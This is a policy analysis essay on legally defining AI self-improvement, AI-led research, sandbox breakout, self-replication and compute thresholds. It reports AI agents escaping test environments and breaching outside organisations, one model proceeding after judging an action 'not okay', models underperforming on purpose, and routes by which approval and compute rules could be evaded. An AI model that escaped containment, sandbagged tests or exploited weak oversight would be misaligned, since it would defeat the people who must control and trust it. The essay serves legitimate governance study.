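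Synthetic data and AI grading affect B more directly, because they determine what it learns. A might write a million worked solutions to mathematics problems, or score a million of B's answers. No engineer can read all of that, so people approve the method and check a sample of the results. This satisfies Casar's condition, since people decided to use the method. The Beijing statement would probably allow this too, although it does not specify whether approving a method counts as approving everything the method produces.

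It is less clear whether Khanna's wording covers AI grading, because some models grade themselves. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and is then trained further with AI judgements as the reward. Khanna's phrase "AI that can train itself" could be read to cover this method. Anthropic developed it to make models less harmful, so a careless definition could outlaw a safety technique.

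Engineers have long used simple programs that try many values for a training setting, such as how large a correction the training algorithm makes after each mistake, and keep the best. ControlAI's definition of found systems is useful because it does not cover these programs if people wrote them by hand. The same search would be illegal if a language model did it, even if both picked the same value. That may still be a sensible distinction, since a language model could go on to change much more than one number.

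The most important case is a supervised AI-led experiment, in which A proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the test and interprets the result while a researcher watches and occasionally steps in. Khanna's ban on recursive self-improvement might cover this if B then led the research on its own successor, since each model would be improving the next. But if self-improvement means that no people are involved at all, a single supervisor would make the process legal. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" is similarly unclear, because A would be doing some, but not all, of the work that a person used to do.

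Some wordings, read literally, could fail to cover even unaided training. If system A builds system B, a lawyer could argue that A has not improved itself, because B is a different model, and that nothing recursive has happened until B builds C. By then the dangerous step has already taken place. The Beijing statement avoids this problem by covering the creation of any new system of similar or greater ability. A statute should do the same and apply from the first generation.

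An AI system can also improve without a new model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that self-improvement will come partly from better tools and orchestration, the software that coordinates several agents. Suppose a system rewrites the program it uses to search its notes and then solves twice as many problems. Its parameters have not changed, so a ban on models that retrain themselves would miss the improvement. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill refers to a system that can modify its own functions. That phrase would probably cover this case, but it could also cover an office assistant that saves a script for filling in expense forms to reuse next month.

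Some politicians omit any condition about human involvement. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams defines as models developing "more sophisticated versions of themselves". A court would have to decide whether that definition covers a model that writes most of its successor's code while engineers check it, as happens every day at frontier developers.

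### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, but that figure covers the whole company, including software for products unrelated to AI research. Both companies are measuring the quantity of code, so a thousand routine lines count for more than ten lines that contain a new idea.

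Two other figures are closer to what a ban on AI-led research would target. Anthropic says that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene.

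All these figures are self-reported, and the companies chose what to count. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. The company could raise or lower the 26% without changing its research, for example by counting a long project as one task or as fifty. At present a high number impresses investors and customers. If a law restricted AI-led research, the companies would have a strong incentive to report a low one, so a statute shouldn't adopt their definitions.

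These practices fall in the middle of the table, and no company claims to have reached unaided training. Casar's condition would therefore not affect current work. *A Narrow Path* would require Anthropic to reassign about a quarter of its research to people and to change how it produces most of its code.

AI has not sped up progress nearly as much as one might expect from the share of code it writes. If writing code used to take a third of a researcher's week, an AI that did all of it instantly would let the researcher get through only 1.5 times as much work. Anthropic's system card of September 2026, the safety report that accompanies a new model, found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR reported a near-doubling in November, which is higher than 1.5 times but compatible with the system card.

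Use is rising quickly. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which AI spending per researcher stayed roughly flat from June into July, then about quadrupled by late August. He guesses that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, not what they get from it, so the increase is not evidence that research sped up fourfold. But it does suggest how fast a practice can spread through a company once a better model arrives. If a legislature bases a definition on how researchers use AI this year, those practices may change before the law takes effect.

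### Whether the ban would cost more than it prevents

In October 2024, a forum reader objected to ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving AI, which the reader thought would be too unpopular or too weak. The reader found most of the plan's other conditions reasonable but called this one extreme. ControlAI wants the ban to prevent an accidental explosion in ability that nobody can supervise, and to keep malicious groups from using AI to build a dangerous system more quickly. The reader replied that the likelihood of the explosion was controversial and that other measures would deal better with malicious groups.

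The ban seemed certain, however, to disrupt research every day. Research is a frontier developer's main activity, so developers would fight hard over the meaning of "major role". The critic held this view fairly tentatively and would have preferred a less disruptive plan based on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get round them.

ControlAI replies that its definition of found systems excludes most software, but this answers only part of the objection. The definition excludes a hand-written search program, yet it still covers the language models that researchers want to use, and it does not specify what counts as a major role in improving AI.

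The arguments for and against the ban have both become stronger since 2024. The danger is less hypothetical now that Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of its research. The ban would also be much more disruptive, because developers have reorganised their work around tools it would prohibit. The critic is right about malicious groups, since anyone willing to build an illegal system is unlikely to obey a rule about which tools to use.

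But the critic underestimates what the condition adds to the rest of the plan. ControlAI's other conditions restrict what finished systems can do, and people have to check each system against them. Unlike control evaluations, a limit on AI-led research would give people time to do these checks. However, a ban on all major AI help is a very burdensome way to gain that time, and a waiting period would interfere much less with ordinary coding.

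### What counts as human approval

Most of the other wordings are based on whether people are involved, so their effect depends on what the law counts as involvement. Casar's condition, "human input", is the weakest. Suppose a researcher tells A to "make B better at mathematics" and goes on holiday. A runs experiments for a week, changes B's training and finishes the new model. This might be legal under Casar's condition because the researcher provided input. Taken literally, the condition would forbid only projects that no person had asked for.

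The Beijing statement is stricter because it requires explicit approval. But a person could approve the original goal, the research plan, each experiment, each change to B's training or the finished model, and a developer that can choose will probably pick whichever requires the fewest decisions. The statement also requires human assistance, presumably so that people can stop an AI from improving itself by withholding their help. But replacing a broken chip is also assistance, so a statute would have to say what kind of help counts.

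The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. If one researcher supervises 40 agents running around the clock, and each finishes an experiment every two hours, they finish 480 experiments a day. If it takes half an hour to understand an experiment, the researcher can check 16 in an eight-hour day, or about 3% of them. To approve all 480 in that time, the researcher would have to make a decision every minute. A company could truthfully report that a person had approved every experiment, even though nobody had understood more than a few.

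This has happened with other legal signatures. In 2010 it emerged that an employee of GMAC Mortgage, an American lender, had been signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours. The law required a signature so that somebody would read the file. Many of the documents stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts, but he had not checked them.

Busy reviewers will also want AI to summarise the experiments. A summary could reduce half an hour of reading to two minutes, but the approval would then depend on the honesty of a system that took part in the research. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each summary would be unlikely to notice spoofed records like those from the Hugging Face attack. Using a different company's model to write the summaries would reduce the risk, though both models might miss the same problems.

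A practical law could require approval for each change to how a large model is trained, but exempt small experiments. If one in twenty of the 480 daily experiments leads to a proposed change, people would have to examine 24 changes a day. At half an hour each, that is 12 hours of work, which two reviewers could manage. The law could limit how many changes one person may approve in a day, and require a named reviewer to write down, without help from the model that proposed the change, what each change does.

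Developers could get around the daily limit by combining many changes into one, so the law would also need to limit the size of each change. Training data would need a separate rule, because a new synthetic dataset might contain billions of words but count as a single change. Reviewers could only read samples and check how A had produced the rest.

Requiring reviewers to understand why each change works would rule out a lot of ordinary research, because engineers often adopt a technique after it succeeds in tests and work out the reason later, if at all. Reviewers can reasonably be expected to explain what a change does, what evidence supports it and what could go wrong. If AI produces changes too complicated for any reviewer to explain in this way, work should stop until somebody can. This requirement would directly address the worry that people will lose their understanding of the systems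 they build, whereas requiring only a signature would not.

The reviewer also has to be free to refuse. An employee who delays a valuable training run may annoy colleagues and lose a bonus, and a supervisor can find someone more agreeable to do the review. The auditors Khanna wants inside every frontier lab would help if they could block a change themselves, but it is unclear whether they could.

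Another House proposal, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026), would collect information on human review before anyone sets a limit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, could sign an agreement to test a developer's model before release only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI had done. This could include an estimate of how much AI had done "without human review" and an explanation of how the developer estimated it. The tests would also have to examine whether the model can do AI research autonomously.

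The bill does not define human review, but vagueness is less of a problem in a disclosure rule than in a criminal law. Developers' explanations would reveal whether they count a one-minute approval as a review, and Congress could use that to write a stricter definition later. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The bill's main weakness is that a developer could avoid disclosure by not signing an agreement with NIST.

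### Restricting the model instead of the work

A law could avoid some of these arguments by restricting which models may do AI research, as Amodei's waiting period does. Inspectors would then only need to know whether anyone had used A for AI research before that became legal, not whether A had played a major role or a supervisor had really paid attention.

Willison's weblog carries a more radical version, in which the company with the highest-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else would have access to it. This could stop the leading company from using its model to extend its lead. But the claim that the frontier would by definition stand still is wrong, because the second-place company could use the best model to build a better one. The frontier would then advance, and the two companies would swap places.

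The proposal would also give developers a reason to rank second. A developer could keep its best model secret and use it for research while a weaker one appeared in the rankings, or it could train a model to do slightly worse on the ranking tests. Both would be harder if the restriction applied to every new model above a certain size, whatever its rank and even if the company hadn't released it. Amodei's waiting period works roughly like this, so it is the better starting point for a bill, with human approval of each training change required after the wait.

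## Defining systems that break out or expand on their own

Two more conditions in *A Narrow Path* concern what an AI system can do, whoever or whatever built it. The first is that no AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment, meaning the computers and networks its operators have assigned to it. The second is that nobody may build unbounded AI, ControlAI's term for a system whose capabilities and behaviour people cannot predict or limit in advance. Lawmakers could adopt either condition without settling how much research AI may do, but they would need a way to prove what a model is capable of.

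### ControlAI's wording

ControlAI restated both conditions in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (March 2025), a reply to a White House request for advice on AI policy. ControlAI proposed that a federal regulator enforce them, even against models too small to need a licence.

The breakout rule forbids AI systems from escaping their designated environments or accessing outside systems, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of this unsafe by design. Without that last condition, an AI system managing a bakery would break the law by emailing a flour mill. The words "even with authorisation" stop a developer from designating the whole internet as the system's environment and then claiming that nothing counts as an escape. But the regulator would have to decide how much access to allow between these extremes, and developers could not learn the limit from the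 statute.

The rule on unbounded AI puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about its "capabilities of concern". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts. For the bakery manager they might be:

- **Objective:** the chance that it damages anyone else's computers is below one in a million a year.
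- **Argument:** it is too bad at hacking to do so.
- **Evidence:** it failed a long series of hacking tests.
- **Scope:** the case covers one shop and the tools the system had during the tests.

Because the rule has no size limit, a student who trains a small model to recognise birds would need a safety case too. The regulator could solve this by publishing one standard case for all models far weaker than those already in wide use.

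### Copying under the Beijing statement

The Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement also covers self-copying. The words "should be able to" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* leave its scope unclear, because "able" could refer to the model's skill or to its opportunity. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI, takes it to mean skill and describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. On that reading, building such a model would break the rule even if the developer contained it securely. If "able" refers to opportunity, secure containment would be enough to comply.

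A statute should also define copying as putting a model's parameters on machines outside the developer's control. Companies run thousands of sessions of the same model at once, and a coding agent may start extra sessions to divide up a job. This is harmless in itself, because the developer can switch off the machines they run on. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes an earlier statement from the same series of meetings, which called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, including all its copies. A developer can do that only if it knows where the copies are.

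European officials already use a similar idea. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that EU guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach for incident reporting. That example covers a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, but it is less clear whether it covers one that breaks into another company's network without moving its parameters.

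### Capability, act and failure to prevent

ControlAI lists environmental breakout as a dangerous capability but proposes forbidding the act of escaping. It then explains that the rule would keep models from becoming capable of evading security measures. A law could forbid the capability, the act, or the developer's failure to prevent the act, and the government would need different evidence for each.

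| What the law forbids | What the government must prove | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a model that could break out | The model has the skills, even if it has never used them | Tests of the model | Tests are simpler than the real world |
| A breakout | The model reached a system outside its environment | The developer's logs and the victim's records | The damage may already have happened |
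| Failing to prevent a breakout | The developer left out a required precaution | Network settings, security plans, access records | Somebody must decide which precautions are enough |

A law against AI systems breaking out or expanding on their own must also specify who can be prosecuted. *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable*, from the cybersecurity vendor Forescout, points out that nobody can prosecute a model. It argues that the organisations running a test are responsible because they configure the environment, grant access and decide which safeguards to relax.

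Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if somebody acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar law on breakouts would make a developer justify its precautions after an escape, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the model intended. Inspectors would still need a separate power to fine developers for poor containment before a model escaped.

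### Tests of self-replication

A capability ban would depend heavily on tests like those of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests split replication into separate tasks and simulate some outside services, such as cloud providers.

The 60% figure does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet in six attempts out of ten. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. Imagine a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but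 its chance of completing all four in a row is only:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 7%

Even a 7% success rate would be alarming if the model could keep trying. In 20 independent attempts, it would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator would therefore need to know both how often a single attempt works and how many failed attempts could go unnoticed.

AISI cautions that models have improved at these skills only in controlled, simplified environments, and that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in reality. But it reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. The tests are therefore more useful to a developer defending its model than to a prosecutor, who could not prove that a model can replicate by showing that it passed them.

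AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously when it published these results, but the results only cover models released up to October 2025. In the Hugging Face attack the following July, OpenAI's agents used control software that could move itself around public cloud services, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure*. This partly resembles the later stages that the 2025 models failed, though control software is far smaller than a frontier model and much easier to move.

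### Breakouts during tests in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes one Claude model's reasoning during its actions. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access and did not limit what it could touch. It recognised that its next action would be a real attack on the real internet, and "not okay", but then decided that the environment was staged and carried on.

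In *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, Morris includes Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies whose agents have escaped their intended boundaries in recent tests. Such tests are unusually risky because researchers may switch off a model's normal safeguards to find out what it can do.

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases would look different in court. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a walled environment. Claude already had an internet connection that nobody meant it to have. If a statute forbade only escapes, Anthropic could argue that its model had used the access it was given. A ban on reaching outside systems would cover both companies. A charge of failing to prevent the incident would be easier to prove against Anthropic, which had made a plain mistake, than against OpenAI, which had a barrier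 that failed.

Both cases can be explained without assuming that a model wanted to be free. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, writes in GeekWire that the intrusions were simply the shortest path to a high score. A law that required the government to prove intent to escape would probably not cover any of these incidents.

"Loss of control" would be a poor substitute for a precise definition of breakout. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that some definitions implicitly include failures of current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. If a statute used the phrase without defining it, a court could interpret it to cover several events in 2026 or nothing that has happened so far.

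### Whether a capability ban would cover models on sale

One of the two models that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. If the law forbids models "capable of evading security measures", as ControlAI's explanation suggests, GPT-5.6 Sol would seem to be illegal. OpenAI could reply that the version customers use has safeguards, which researchers may switch off in tests. This is a fair defence if the law bans only the sale of dangerous models. It is weak against a ban on building them, because a thief or a careless employee could run the model without its safeguards.

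A ban on models that can defeat competent containment works as intended even when it covers ordinary products. A developer might blame the ban's wording, but the fault lies with the model. Being on sale is no evidence that a product is safe, and these products have broken into other companies' computers without anyone asking them to.

ControlAI's wording is flawed because "security measures" could mean anything from a guessable password to the defences of a military network. Almost any coding model can get past the weakest of these. A statute should name a containment standard and define these systems by whether they can defeat it. Claude's breaches provide little evidence of whether it could, since the test had no working barrier between the model and the internet.

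Banning every model with breakout skills would also take useful tools from network defenders, because finding a weakness to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and finds that they instead set capability thresholds at which a developer must add new protections. Congress could make that a legal duty for models with breakout skills and ban only those that can complete the whole process of self-replication, an ability with few legitimate uses.

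### Whether anyone can prove that a system is bounded

"Unbounded" describes what people know about a system as much as the system itself. *Bounded AI might be viable* quotes the researcher Adam Shimi, who uses the word for effects "of unknown magnitude". An unchanged model could therefore go from unbounded to bounded because somebody invented a better test. In court, the government would only have to show that the developer's safety case was missing or weak.

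It is easy to disprove a claimed limit, since one success at a supposedly impossible task is enough. Proving a limit is much harder. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, its chance of failing n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 5% of the time, so ten failures can rule out only higher success rates with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Evidence from many related tasks helps, but counting failures will rarely let a developer show that a disaster is extremely unlikely.

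The calculation also assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, and that better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task) can raise performance without changing the model. On a set of programming problems in late 2024, scaffolding raised average success by almost 40%. A limit that holds at release may therefore fail when a customer connects the model to better software.

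*Bounded AI might be viable* suggests limiting a system's ability separately in each area, so that it can do what people want but is too weak at the skills that would make it dangerous. This is plausible for a model that predicts protein shapes. The AI bakery manager is a harder case, because if it can repair the shop's website, it has already learned some of what a hacker needs to know.

Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. It would aim for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it does not propose a number. Congress would have to set that limit or tell the regulator to. The rule would ban every frontier model if "robust" meant certain, and almost none if it meant that the developer had written a persuasive document.

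### Predicting a model before training it

ControlAI's rule applies to development as well as deployment, so a developer would need its safety case before training, when there is no model to test. *A Narrow Path* itself says that people cannot currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before they develop it. If that is right, no frontier developer could comply, and the rule would effectively ban training frontier models.

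Developers can predict some results of training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately forecast the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems. But it said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and regulators care much more about abilities such as hacking than about loss.

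Trends in hacking ability are an unreliable basis for forecasts. AISI estimated in its trends report that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months or so. By May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Errors in the estimated doubling time compound quickly. If models can do one-hour tasks today, a doubling time of eight months implies four-hour tasks in 16 months, but one of four months implies 16-hour tasks.

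A law could require the developer to state, before training, the highest level it expected the model to reach in hacking, self-replication and any other ability the regulator named, which is more realistic than requiring an exact prediction. Inspectors would test partly trained versions at fixed points. If a version exceeded the stated level, training would stop until the developer had explained why and made a new safety case. The tests would have to continue through reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of skill at long tasks after the main training run. A developer might state very high levels to avoid interruptions, but then it would have to argue that a model that good at hacking was safe to build.

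## Setting compute thresholds and controlling training resources

Regulators can find out how many chips a developer is using to train a model, even if they cannot predict what the model will be able to do. The *Science* article by Cohen and colleagues therefore proposes that governments not only ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents but also put "stringent controls" on the resources needed to build them, so that the law would apply to a developer before it had finished a dangerous agent.

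### From dangerous abilities to controlled resources

The controls would work in three steps:

1. Regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control and estimate the resources it would take to build one.
2. Anyone who has those resources must report them.
3. The government restricts how the holders may use the resources and whom they may pass them on to.

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls as the last two steps. These would cover training resources, including computing power, large trained models and training code. Suppose regulators decide that nobody could build a dangerous agent with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company with enough chips to perform that many in a year would have to register the chips. A company that had already trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have to register the model, because a buyer could start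 from it and do only the last tenth of the work. Neither company could sell these resources to an unapproved customer.

The hardest part of setting a threshold is estimating the smallest amount of resources anyone would need to build a dangerous agent. That amount depends on the cleverest team, not the average one, and regulators would have no example to measure until somebody had built such an agent. Cohen acknowledged to the Center for AI Policy that counting operations is "rough" and "crude".

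Chips are the easiest of these resources to control. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software is harder to control because it costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily.

A trained model is a set of files, so controlling it mostly means preventing those files from being leaked or published. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes banning long-term planning agents until developers can prove them safe, and banning the publication of any model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The publication ban would not affect models that are already public, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, available for download since July 2024. Training code takes up even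 less space than a model. A ban on publishing it would probably be challenged in court, because a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

### The proposed thresholds

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Aaron Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Aguirre and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, would both ban runs above 10²⁷ and regulate those above 10²⁵. The two bills in Congress set thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ but attach different consequences to them.

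| Training operations | Proposal | What happens above the threshold | Examples of models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders and Casar | Pause until a new department has rules | GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| 10²⁶ | Hawley | Federal testing programme | Grok 4 (2025) |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre, Miotti | Ban | None when Aguirre wrote in March 2025 |

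Each threshold also covers the models listed further down the table. Most of these figures are estimates. One rule of thumb, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* describes, is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

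6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

The same rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Many companies no longer publish these numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, has used indirect evidence to estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

The threshold in the House bill therefore covers GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but not DeepSeek-V3, which is better at most tasks. A company could legally keep improving DeepSeek-V3 while the pause stopped work on GPT-4. Hawley's threshold would cover neither model, which matters less for a testing programme aimed at the largest developers than it would for a ban.

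*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also proposes limiting how fast a system may run, so that no AI can operate too quickly for people to control. The limit would start at 10²⁰ operations a second, the full speed of about 100,000 good chips from 2023. Companies would have to report any system running above 10¹⁸ operations a second. The training cap is broader than those proposed in Congress because it applies to all the computation that goes into a model's output.

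The speed limit is very generous. A model that uses a trillion parameters at a time needs roughly two trillion operations to produce one token. If each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test had run such a model at 100 tokens a second, together they would have needed:

1,200 × 100 × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

This estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published the size of its models, but it is about a quarter of the level at which Aguirre would require a report. Half a million such agents could work together before reaching the cap. Aguirre intends the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence and acknowledges that it is too blunt to stop less extreme systems that could still do great damage. For those, he relies on licensing and on making developers liable for the harm they cause.

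### Counting the operations

A law with a threshold needs rules for counting. Guidelines under the EU's AI Act allow a developer to calculate the total from its hardware:

number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Suppose a company runs 4,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold in the House bill, but at 30% it is 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below. The company measures this percentage itself.

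*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new family of language models, applies this method stage by stage. During reinforcement learning, a second AI model running on 32 separate chips scored the answers, and the developer counted those chips in the total. A less careful developer could have left them out by arguing that they were used only for scoring.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ambiguities of this kind create loopholes, and recommends that counting rules should not discourage developers from reducing risks. If safety training counts towards the limit, a company just below it has a reason to do less safety training. But if safety training is exempt, the company has a reason to label as much of its training as possible as safety training. It would be simpler to count everything and set the threshold slightly higher.

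### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach the same result. The next table shows how this would affect a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Keep the Future Human cites the estimate for image recognition, and Cunningham and colleagues used those for pretraining and the whole training process to study self-improvement. The other two rates are assumptions.

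| Yearly reduction in compute | Basis | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Estimate for image recognition | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | Estimate for pretraining | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | Assumption: double the pretraining rate | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | Estimate for the whole training process | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | Assumption: faster than all these estimates | 3.9 × 10²³ |

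After two years at any of these rates, a developer could build the system while staying well below a threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ would still barely cover it at the two slowest rates.

Each estimate is also highly uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, and after two years the high and low estimates would differ by a factor of more than eight. Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a small team may see smaller gains than those measured at leading companies.

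As the compute needed for a given result falls, so does the cost. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and averages 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million. At the fastest rate in the table, the same result would cost about $680,000 two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Anyone who could afford a house could then break the law, where before only a few large companies could.

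CFG recommends lowering its threshold periodically for this reason, but a note at the top of the same document proposes raising it once people consider the models above it safe, so that it stays at the frontier. Both are sensible, but they serve different purposes, and a single number in a statute cannot serve both for long. The threshold for a ban on dangerous systems has to follow the compute needed to build one, which falls over time, while the threshold for a duty that applies only to the leading developers has to follow the compute they use, which has been rising.

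Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. A national law could make the reduction automatic. For example, the threshold for a ban could fall to a third of its previous level every year unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure. The law would then get stricter even if the regulator failed to act because it was short of staff or under pressure from companies. With a fixed threshold, the same inaction would let the law weaken as algorithms improved.

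### What training compute leaves out

Even a compute threshold adjusted for algorithmic progress is a poor indicator of whether a system is a long-term planning agent. Most training compute goes into learning to predict text, which Cohen would exempt, and the later training that could end the exemption may add very little to the total. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training run.

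Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a text predictor. If another 1% of training turned it into an agent, the total would be about 9.6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold in the House bill. Long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks takes more compute, but not necessarily much more. DeepSeek said that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of what it said V3's training had cost.

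Scher and colleagues deal with this by setting a separate limit of 10²³ operations on later training. That is 1% of the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵, so it would permit typical fine-tuning of a model at that threshold but stop most attempts to train a large model intensively as an agent. It would also stop a lot of harmless work, such as using the same amount of later training to make a model better at translation.

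Total training compute does not reliably indicate which of a company's models is more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more by training a smaller model intensively after the main run. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually want to scale up both stages of training, but a law that ranked risk by training compute that year would have treated GPT-4.5, the less capable model, as the more dangerous one.

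Developers can also make a system more capable by letting it compute for longer when it is in use. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts raise the chance of success to:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

*Beyond Training* (2026) examines existing laws and finds that every threshold depends on training compute and none creates a duty based on compute during use. It also lists ways for a developer to get frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Someone else may have paid for the large model, and its compute may not count toward the small model's total.

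A second threshold could cover compute during use, but agents could evade it by sharing work and saving results. Another problem, which Osogami points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, is that researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of compute than with training compute. The relationship varies with the task and the model, and companies design some models to reason with little compute, so the same number of operations could mean very different levels of ability.

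### Self-improvement in small runs

Compute thresholds are even less suitable for a ban on self-improvement, because much of the research consists of small experiments. A company could run 10,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, for a total of 10²⁵, and each run would use only a ten-thousandth of the House bill's threshold. Companies already work in roughly this way. Epoch AI estimated that most of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of the models it released.

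AI systems can also improve models without a new main training run. The PostTrainBench benchmark measures how much an AI system can improve an existing model whose parameters are public. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7% and outperformed every leading AI agent it was compared with. Locus also beat the human baseline, but only with a huge amount of compute. This compute use is useful to a regulator because many small runs together can still occupy a large data centre.

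Limiting large data centres would slow the search for better algorithms but not stop it. One reader of *A Narrow Path* doubted that monitoring these data centres would be enough to stop it, and was partly right, because a researcher with a few hundred chips can find a better training method. But developers need large runs to test whether a method that works on a small model still works on a big one, and AI systems that do this research need chips to run on.

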